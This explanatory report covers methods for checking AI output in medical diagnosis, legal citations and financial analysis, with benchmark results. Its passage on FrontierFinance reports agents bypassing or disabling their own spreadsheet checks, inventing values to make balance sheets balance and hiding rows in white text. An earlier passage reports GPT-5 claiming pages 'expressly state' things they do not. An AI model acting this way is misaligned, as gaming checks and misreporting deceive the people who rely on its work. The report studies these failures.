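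The researchers tested GLEAN on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a research database, for patients with one of three abdominal diseases. The agent could ask for examinations and tests before it gave a diagnosis. For each of two open models, the researchers used 2,000 runs, half of which ended in a wrong diagnosis. The same model served as agent and checker, so any advantage had to come from the guidelines and the method. The table shows discrimination scores for the larger model, Qwen3-30B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

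| Check | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks whether each finding fits its diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreement among 16 runs | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Model judges the whole run with one guideline | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Self-review did worst or nearly worst on each disease. Agreement among runs, which also needs no outside information, did surprisingly well. GLEAN was only sometimes better than these simpler checks when it used a single guideline, but clearly better when it used three. Its scores also help in choosing between attempts. When Qwen3-30B tried each case 16 times and GLEAN picked the best-rated diagnosis, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3%, compared with 70% when the choice was based on agreement among the runs.

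The best evidence that the guidelines themselves matter comes from an experiment with the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Discrimination across the three diseases was 0.86 with the full text of one guideline, 0.76 with only a short abstract, and 0.63 with an empty placeholder. The checker still went through every step and the statistical method was the same, so the method works poorly without the medical content. A hospital should expect the same problem with a rare disease that has no guideline.

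GLEAN can fail in other ways, most of which the experiments didn't test. Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines may be flawed or out of date. Patient records can also be wrong. If a laboratory swaps two patients' samples, each step can follow the guideline and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. Patients with several illnesses are difficult because GLEAN looks up guidelines for one main diagnosis. For example, doctors often give patients with pancreatitis a lot of fluid, which can be dangerous if the patient also has heart failure. Giving fluid could follow the pancreatitis guideline but violate a heart failure guideline that GLEAN never retrieved.

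The results for the fifth step are also somewhat inflated. The researchers took the rival diagnoses from the agent's other answers for patients known to have the same disease. When the agent was wrong, the rivals would therefore often have included the right answer, a hint that wouldn't be available in a hospital. The table leaves this step out. Finally, the researchers couldn't use commercial models as agents because of restrictions on MIMIC data. A frontier model has probably learned many of these guidelines in training, so showing it the guidelines might help less.

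A model may learn a medical guideline in training, but it can't learn a patient's test results that way. In one of the GLEAN paper's examples, an agent suspects diverticulitis. The patient's history fits, but the physical examination doesn't match the guideline on tenderness and fever, and GLEAN's confidence drops to 0.5. Blood tests raise it again, and a CT scan confirms the diagnosis. A better model might have known what the guideline requires, but it couldn't have worked out this patient's blood count by rereading its notes.

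### Where models do better than physicians

Physicians working without AI are not necessarily safer. For the first version of NOHARM, ten internists answered 30 of the cases using the internet and medical references but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than they did on safety, while the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the physicians on completeness, meaning that it more often recommended every important action, and it was no less restrained about recommending doubtful ones.

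Current models probably help most with completeness. They can list tests, warnings and follow-up visits in seconds, without fatigue or time pressure. However, the scoring rewards this completeness. Wu and colleagues point out that general physicians may not see all the counselling and follow-up as their job, so some of their omissions may reflect what they chose to write down.

In a randomised study from 2026, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, but many physicians barely used it. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. The researchers calculated that adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced better scores than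 either alone, because the physicians had also thought of things that GPT-5.4 missed.

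## Invented and misused citations in court filings

Doctors can disagree about the right treatment, but anyone with a good legal database can check whether a court case exists. Even so, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about filings that contained hallucinations, the term courts and researchers use for material invented by AI. Most are citations, the references to earlier decisions that support a legal argument.

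### From one brief to 2,334 cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers in New York had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

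In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to the summary in Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he punished them not only for the original mistake but also for misleading the court in bad faith once the problem came up. The copies of the opinions were worthless as evidence because they came from the same program as the citations.

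Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, counts a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and occasionally if AI use was only alleged. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 cases in 12 countries in about May 2025. The total was 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds of the cases come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list had 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

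New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database held 1,633 cases in late June, according to freeCodeCamp, and grew by about 700 in the next five months. Only 493 of its cases date from the third and fourth quarters, so roughly 200 of the additions were older cases that Charlotin had only just found. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way. But people now use AI to help write far more filings. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers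 found signs of AI in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. If the number of bad filings is merely stable while AI use grows, AI-assisted filings are getting better on average.

Large, well-prepared firms have also filed faulty citations. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent firm that advises OpenAI, filed an urgent brief with more than 40 of them, including nonexistent cases and misquotations. According to freeCodeCamp, the opposing lawyers found the errors, and the firm had to write to the judge hoping to avoid sanctions.

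In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and false statements of the law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer's firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he led its AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, he had to pay $2,500 personally, but the court didn't penalise the firm.

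In another failed correction, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that cited more of them, according to Masnick's *ai hallucinations*. In both disputes, the lawyers knew that their first version was faulty but still didn't check the new one against the actual decisions.

### The duty to verify

American lawyers are responsible for what they file, however they wrote it. Most states base their rules of conduct on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which require competence (Rule 1.1) and honesty towards the court (Rule 3.3). *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) explains that these rules require a lawyer to verify before filing that each cited authority supports the claim attached to it. In federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies that its legal arguments rest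 on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and Hicks notes that appeals courts have begun to quote him.

The duty to check citations doesn't depend on whether AI caused the error. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough, but she denied using generative AI for that section and couldn't explain where the citations came from. The court didn't settle whether AI was involved. It struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) found that a commercial tracker had still listed the case as an AI incident, so such trackers can overcount AI incidents as well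 as undercount them.

Some courts now explicitly require lawyers to check their citations. Florida is changing its rules so that people submitting filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for citing fabricated authorities but refused to award any money to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications. Verma reads this as a sign that lawyers may have to check their opponents' citations too, though the law on this is still developing.

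Penalties vary widely. A federal judge in Massachusetts found fictitious citations in three filings in an insurance dispute, barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). People without lawyers can lose their claims, and a Maine court dismissed one such person's complaint as early as June 2023.

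It isn't clear how well sanctions deter anyone. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes a federal court in Indiana that imposed a heavier penalty because lighter ones had not worked. But larger fines don't solve the problems the paper describes. Lawyers often blame a lack of time, and people who represent themselves may not know that AI invents cases and may have no access to a commercial database.

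### How often ChatGPT invents a case

Liu and colleagues at Princeton also measured how often models invent citations. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

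A citation counted as invented if no such case existed or if its name and reference didn't match. One document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", for example. The reference means page 348 of volume 995 in a series of federal court reports, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The difference between the last two rates is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

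Newer models also put more citations in each document, so even a low rate of invention can leave many documents with at least one invented citation. If each citation has the same independent chance of being invented, a document with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing an invented one at GPT-4o's best rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. With 40 citations, the chance is 39% even at GPT-4o's best rate. In practice, invented citations probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, which would leave more documents without any.

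The newer models also cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other sources, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o release. Obscure cases take longer to verify and are harder to find in free archives. They might also be easier to get wrong, but that can't fully explain GPT-5.1's higher rate of invented cases, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and invented the fewest.

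Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem will not correct itself as models improve seems too strong. Their experiment covers only one company's models, the newest of which is now a year old, and Charlotin's count of new cases has fallen since they described such filings as steadily growing. But their measure is lenient, because it counts as errors only the citations that a lookup can expose, so a real case cited for something it doesn't say passes as correct.

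### Legal research tools

People who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Early chatbots had no legal database to search, and in a 2024 study cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), their hallucination rates on questions about federal court cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

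Publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell tools that search a legal database and give the results to a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to UNC Law Library, a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Later papers describe this finding differently. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) calls the errors fabricated citations, while *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls them incorrect or misgrounded answers, meaning answers that are wrong or that their sources don't support. The second description is right, so a tool that never invented a case could still have a high error rate in this study.

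*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of commercial tools, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular American state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that takes government lawyers over six months to compile. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%.

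Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that exist, but only half of its yes answers were correct, so a lawyer using it would waste time on rules that don't exist. Lexis+ AI's yes answers were correct more often, at 69%, but it found only 29% of the rules.

STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. Many of its apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the government's survey, and correcting these raised its score to 92%. The researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so only the uncorrected figures can be compared fairly. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit, which may have reduced Westlaw's accuracy.

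A legal research tool's error rate depends a good deal on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems that answer questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law. In the best system, which combined GPT-5 with a simple keyword search, only 1.5% of the claims about data protection were unsupported or contradicted. But an average answer contained 18 claims, so 20% of the answers had at least one bad claim. Across all eight systems and both bodies of law, that share ranged from 8% to 48%. When GPT-5 was combined with a different search method, 36% of its data protection answers had at least one bad claim.

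Charlotin has followed how legal tech vendors advertise their products and concluded that most made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

### Using an agent to check citations

If AI makes citation errors faster than people can check them, perhaps AI could also do the checking. To test this, Liu and colleagues divided these errors into five types, based on real filings.

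| Error | Example | Share found by GPT-5 with search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | The reference leads to no case | Over 80% |
| Wrong name | One real case's name with another's reference | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | "Resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% |

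One dataset combines 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs with 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. The briefs were filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and half of the passages had errors deliberately added. Only 42 of the language models' statements were correct. Of the 1,300 items, 390 were held back for the test.

Five models checked the passages, once from memory and once as agents that could search CourtListener and the web. Each agent had up to 30 steps and kept a written record that marked every citation as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tried Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on its failures, but the agent lost track of its verdicts when the search grew long. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8.

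In the table, "found" is the share of errors the model flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of its flags that were errors. F1 combines the two into one score, twice their product divided by their sum.

| Model | Found, with tools | Correct flags | F1 | Found, no tools | Correct flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
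| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 45.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 25.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 35.1% | 14.6% | 20.7% |

The study reports an F1 score of 55% in its abstract, for GPT-5 in the researchers' own agent, and a best score of 68.8% in its conclusion, for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. GPT-5 found more of the errors, so it would suit a lawyer willing to check every flag before filing. A court clerk with hundreds of filings to screen might prefer Claude Code, whose flags were right three times out of four.

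Search tools helped every model find more errors, but they lowered the share of flags that were correct for three of the five, partly because CourtListener's archive is incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it took a failed search as proof. GPT-5 flagged 25%, and it verified another 40 citations through other sources. A missing record can mean that the case is fake or that the archive has a gap, so outside feedback is only useful if the model interprets it correctly.

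Some of GPT-5's misses look fixable. When it missed nonexistent cases, wrong names or misquotations, the researchers found that 37% of the time it had run out of steps before reaching the citation. It repeated an identical citation lookup in 40% of its runs, which wasted steps. Another 31% of the misses came from lapses such as stopping early or overlooking part of the text. Newer agents will probably be better at avoiding both kinds of miss.

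Wrong page numbers are harder to fix because the official ones for many cases are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A stronger model would have the same problem without a subscription to one of these services.

The benchmark also understates the share of flags that would be false alarms in practice. Half of its brief passages contained a planted error, and a careful firm's brief would contain far fewer. Even so, GPT-5's agent found more than ten real citation typos that the original lawyers had missed years before.

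### Right case, wrong page

Verma, who works at Bloomberg, separately tested the harder part of the job, which is deciding whether the cited material supports a passage of legal text. Each of 14 model configurations received both the passage and the material, so none had to search. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some unchanged and altered others by substituting a different case or changing only the page number.

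Models caught 93% to 100% of substituted cases when the substitute came from an unrelated document, and 74% to 93% when it came from earlier in the same opinion and so dealt with similar matters. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows the share of wrong page numbers that four of the models caught and the share of correct citations that each flagged.

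| Model | Opinions: caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.4 caught about as many wrong pages as the much older GPT-4o but raised far fewer false alarms. Without extended reasoning, it caught fewer wrong pages, only 48.5% in opinions and 64% in briefs.

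GPT-5 sometimes made crude mistakes. In one example, a passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that wasn't on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably be reassured.

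Verma thinks models treat a passage as support for a claim when the two only share a topic. Two pages of the same opinion usually discuss the same dispute in the same vocabulary, so a citation to the wrong page looks plausible. A second model reviewing the citation might well accept it too, since reviewers often share the errors of the model they check.

Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 73.2% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 59.8%, but its false alarms rose from 13.1% to 19.5%. Verma concludes that the instruction made models more likely to flag any citation, but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. This fits most of the models, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while its false alarms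 rose by only one point.

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of them with the wrong page. At GPT-5.4's rates for court opinions, before the extra instruction, it would on average

- catch 2 × 0.598, or about 1.2, of the wrong pages
- miss the other 0.8
- flag 38 × 0.131, or about 5, of the good citations.

Only about one flag in five would point to a real error. At the rates for briefs, which are more suitable here, the model would on average catch 1.6 wrong pages, miss 0.4 and flag 5.5 good citations. If the two errors are independent, it would have a 67% chance of catching both, compared with 36% at the rates for opinions.

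A lawyer could save time this way by reading six or seven citations closely instead of 40, and would remove more than half of the errors. But the lawyer's duty covers all 40. The flags are also weak evidence that a brief has a problem, because a brief with no errors would still get five or six. An agent that deleted every flagged citation without human review would remove several sound authorities for each bad one.

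These tests probably overstate the practical harm somewhat. A page number that is off by a few pages is a nuisance, but a judge can usually find the right passage nearby. Verma uses wrong page numbers because changing only the page number is an easy way to create a citation to a real case that doesn't support the claim. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the apparent misses and false alarms may have been correct. The strongest models of December 2026 weren't tested and may do considerably better.

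### What a database settles

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A lookup in a complete database |
| Do the name and reference match? | The same lookup |
| Are the quoted words on the cited page? | A text search, if the page numbers are available |
| Has a later court overturned the decision? | Mostly a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
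| Does the case support the claim? | A person who reads it |
| Does the argument help the client? | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Lawyers can already automate the first two checks. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its archive, according to Hicks. It is also building a free citator, because the existing ones require a paid subscription.

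Finding a cited case in a legal database shows that it exists, but failing to find it proves that it is fake only if the database is complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that reported hallucination rates also depend on completeness, because a checker with an incomplete database counts real citations as invented. CanLII, a free public database in Canada, has generally complete coverage of court judgments since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal said that a simple search was enough to check whether a case exists. Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't assume checking is this easy. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and commercial services can bill up to $100 for a search.

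A program can remove invented citations when all the genuine ones are in one document. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a cheap language model to summarise about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. A separate program listed the references in each judgment and its summary, converted both lists to a standard format, and deleted any reference from the summary that it couldn't find in the judgment. This filter needs no legal understanding, but it would not detect a genuine reference attached to the wrong issue.

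Quotations should be checked automatically more often than they are. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page with a quotation in Verma's test, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A text search would have exposed most of these errors, though it would need to allow for brackets, omissions and scanning mistakes. It would also have exposed the original brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*. But after the lawyer removed the quotation marks, somebody had to read the cases because there were no quotations to search for.

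Judging whether a decision supports a claim takes legal judgement. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, it depends on the decision's wording, jurisdiction, date and court, the stage the case had reached, and whether the decision still stands. For example, a ruling that a claim may go to trial doesn't establish that the claim is true. Researchers have started to build tests of whether models can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) does this with recent decisions from New York's highest court.

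Even a brief whose citations are all accurate can harm the client. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking citations won't reveal a dropped argument, just as it won't reveal a test missing from a treatment plan.

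## Checking answers about company accounts

Like a citation to the wrong page, a figure from a company's accounts can be real but wrong, because it belongs to another year, company or line of the accounts. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a case in which a user asks for net sales in fiscal 2024. The income statement lists $4,210.6 million for 2024 and $3,987.2 million for 2023, and the model answers with the 2023 figure. When it checks its draft, it finds that number in the statement and leaves the answer unchanged.

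Confirming that a number appears in the filing doesn't show that it is the right number, because companies print last year's figures beside this year's and often report several similar measures, such as net debt with and without leases. A useful check has to establish the number's unit and which company, period and accounting concept it refers to.

A review can also make a correct answer wrong. In another illustration, capital expenditure rises from $1,142 million to $1,284 million, and the draft correctly gives the increase as 12.4%. The reviewing model divides by the later figure instead of the earlier one and changes the answer to 11.1%.

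### Revising only the doubtful drafts

Guo and colleagues designed a method called Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR) to avoid both mistakes. They list the facts that a complete answer must state correctly, including what each number refers to, and call these its requirements. A draft's miss rate, m, is the share of requirements it fails to meet. Applied to requirements instead of whole answers, the break-even rule says that a revision step with recovery rate f and damage rate d helps on average when

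m > d / (f + d)

Nobody knows the miss rate of a new draft, so CAR has to estimate it. It works as follows:

1. The model inspects its draft without changing it and answers five yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the draft leaves something out, attaches a number to the wrong thing, lacks evidence, contains a calculation error or misinterprets what the user asked for.
2. A simple statistical model combines these answers with features of the text, such as the length of the question, to estimate the miss rate. If the estimate is below the break-even point, the draft stands.
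3. Otherwise, CAR finds the 50 most similar questions in a set of examples with known errors, and chooses checks that suit the errors models made there. One such check traces a figure to its row and column.
4. CAR points the model to the passage, sentence or calculation that most needs checking.
5. The model may add a short passage of up to 80 tokens (roughly 60 words), or replace at most two pieces of text covering no more than 20% of the draft.

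The model works from the same extracts from filings when it drafts and when it revises, so the review gives it no new information about the company. But the method does depend on outside information, in the form of labelled questions collected beforehand. The researchers used between 910 and 6,251 of these for each benchmark, and a bank would need a similar collection to set its own break-even points.

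### What each method recovers and damages

Guo and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small. These models have 8 to 24 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The questions came from FinRank (135 questions with misleadingly similar passages), Fin-RATE (1,500 questions, many comparing companies or years) and FinQA (1,147 calculations).

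The comparison included CAR and four other methods, all starting from the same drafts. The simplest gives the model one general instruction to check and revise the draft. Another takes a majority vote among three such reviews. In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions about its draft, answers them without looking at the draft, and then revises. RARR compares the draft's claims with the evidence and edits only those that don't match.

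The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The break-even miss rates follow from the other two rates.

| Method | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Miss rate above which it helps | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% | 1 |
| Vote of three reviews | 9.8% | 5.5% | 36% | 3 |
| Chain-of-verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 4 |
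| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% | 3.58 |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | 13% | 1.54 |

Suppose a set of drafts must meet 1,000 requirements and misses 300 of them. At these rates, the general check would recover about 24 of the missed requirements but damage about 47 of those already met, leaving the answers worse. CAR would recover about 44 and damage about 15.

The accuracy scores fit this pattern. The general check slightly lowered accuracy for all three models on FinQA, where 63% to 70% of the drafts were right, and slightly raised it on Fin-RATE, where at most 17% were right. CAR raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Its lead over RARR was small, less than one point on FinQA, and RARR got one more question right than CAR on FinRank with Qwen3-14B. CAR had a clearer advantage in token use, with 35% fewer tokens than RARR after the first draft.

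CAR's break-even point of 13% makes its edits look safer than they are, because it includes the roughly 46% of drafts that CAR left alone and so couldn't damage. Among the drafts it tried to repair, CAR recovered 20.3% of missed requirements and damaged 5.3% of those already met, for a break-even point of about 21%. In trials that repaired every draft in the labelled sets, the break-even points were 40% on FinRank, 44% on Fin-RATE and 54% on FinQA, about as poor as the general check's.

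Those trials are not quite comparable with the final test. CAR recovered 14.6% of errors in the final test, compared with an average of about 11% in the trials when it repaired every draft. Leaving some drafts alone can't increase the number of errors repaired, so the gap must have another cause. The trials assigned checks at random and allowed some unlimited rewrites, which may explain it.

Switching off parts of the method gives better evidence about the edits. On FinRank with Qwen3-14B, CAR got 35.6% of questions right. Without the limit on edits it got 27.4%, below the original drafts' 31.1%. On FinQA with Mistral Small, removing the limit cut accuracy from 73% to 69%, again below the original drafts. Repairing every draft lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on FinRank and 2.4 on FinQA. Deciding when to revise and limiting what may change therefore both seem to matter.

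Claude Sonnet 5 judged which requirements each answer met, and it agreed with human judgements in 91.8% of a sample. Its error rate is therefore probably higher than the damage rates in the table, so the gap between 2.4% for RARR and 2.1% for CAR means little. The gap between CAR and the general check is more trustworthy. On FinQA, which is scored without such a judge, CAR also came first and the general check last for all three models.

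### The same error in stronger models

Much stronger models still attach real numbers to the wrong things, though less often. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about American filings, scoring separately whether a number matched its source and whether it referred to what the agent claimed. Asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. One firm in the group held 256 shares, but the whole group held 2,854,645.

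Between 68% and 82% of each agent's failing claims had this kind of error, which also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. In ordinary financial statements, it affected only 0.7% of GPT-6 Astra's scored claims, 1.8% of Claude's and 5.4% of DeepSeek's. In reports of large investors' shareholdings, it affected 17% to 34% of scored claims, and more than half of the claims about group totals.

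The strongest models therefore seem to do well when a label beside the number gives its meaning, but much worse when the meaning depends on a rule printed elsewhere, such as which firms count as part of a group. The agents also had to use a fixed search system that often missed relevant passages, so better tools might prevent some of these errors. The results for group totals cover only nine groups, but an expert's review suggests that the automatic scoring was, if anything, too generous to the agents.

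### Agents that build financial models

Analysts also build financial models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a company's accounts or estimate its value. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building these models from public filings. On ten of the tasks, graders compared the agents' work with that of finance professionals. The professionals scored 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%, though GPT-5.4 beat the professional on three of the ten tasks. The agents took less than an hour on average, compared with 18 hours for the professionals.

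The averages don't show that some of the work was unusable. The graders thought six of Opus 4.6's spreadsheet models, two of GPT-5.4's and one of the professionals' would take longer to repair than to redo. Both agents often typed in fixed numbers where the spreadsheet needed formulas, so changing an assumption would not update the results. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with some text in white, to imitate a built-in spreadsheet function.

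Krumdick and colleagues found that neither agent meaningfully checked its own work. When the agents did include checks in their spreadsheets, they sometimes bypassed them or made them ineffective. In several cases, an agent invented an implausible value to make the balance sheet balance. A check proves little if the agent can change the figures until it passes. Opus 4.6 often opened its finished spreadsheets to inspect them and GPT-5.4 mostly didn't, but Opus still scored lower.

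Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a poor substitute for the human graders. It consistently scored the agents' work too highly, even with a detailed marking guide, although the guide raised its correlation with the human scores from 0.20 to 0.62. The agents tested are now several generations old, and different people graded the professionals' work and the agents' work, so the gap between professionals and agents is uncertain.

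### What a program can check

Accountants record every transaction in at least two places, so a program can test whether the records match. A mismatch may still have an innocent explanation.

| Relationship | Possible innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Assets equal liabilities plus equity | Rounding |
| Net income is the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement | Rounding |
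| Closing cash on the cash flow statement equals cash on the balance sheet | Rounding |
| The lines in a section add up to its total | The extract leaves out some lines |
| Last year's closing balance equals this year's opening balance | The company restated last year's accounts |
| Retained earnings change by net income minus dividends and share buybacks | The extract leaves out dividends or buybacks |

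*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested how many errors such rules catch by changing one number at a time in the accounts of 43 large American companies. A program that checked 15 relationships found 52.8% of the errors. It caught every mismatch between two statements, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of errors between years. It raised no false alarms, because Panda chose relationships that held exactly in the unaltered accounts. With 30 relationships, the program found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts.

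Language models had a similar problem. Panda gave 14 of them the same 105 sets of accounts, 43 correct and 62 altered. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the correct sets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 105, so their verdicts didn't separate correct accounts from altered ones. In Cisco's correct accounts, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35 billion. The addition was right, so a calculator wouldn't have helped. The totals differed because the extract left out Cisco's other current assets.

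The instructions probably made this worse, because they listed simplified sums for the models to check. With the same instructions, the older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm. But some of the altered numbers had suspicious decimals, and when Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 found only 79% of the errors. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything, so a firm can't assume that a newer model from the same company will check better.

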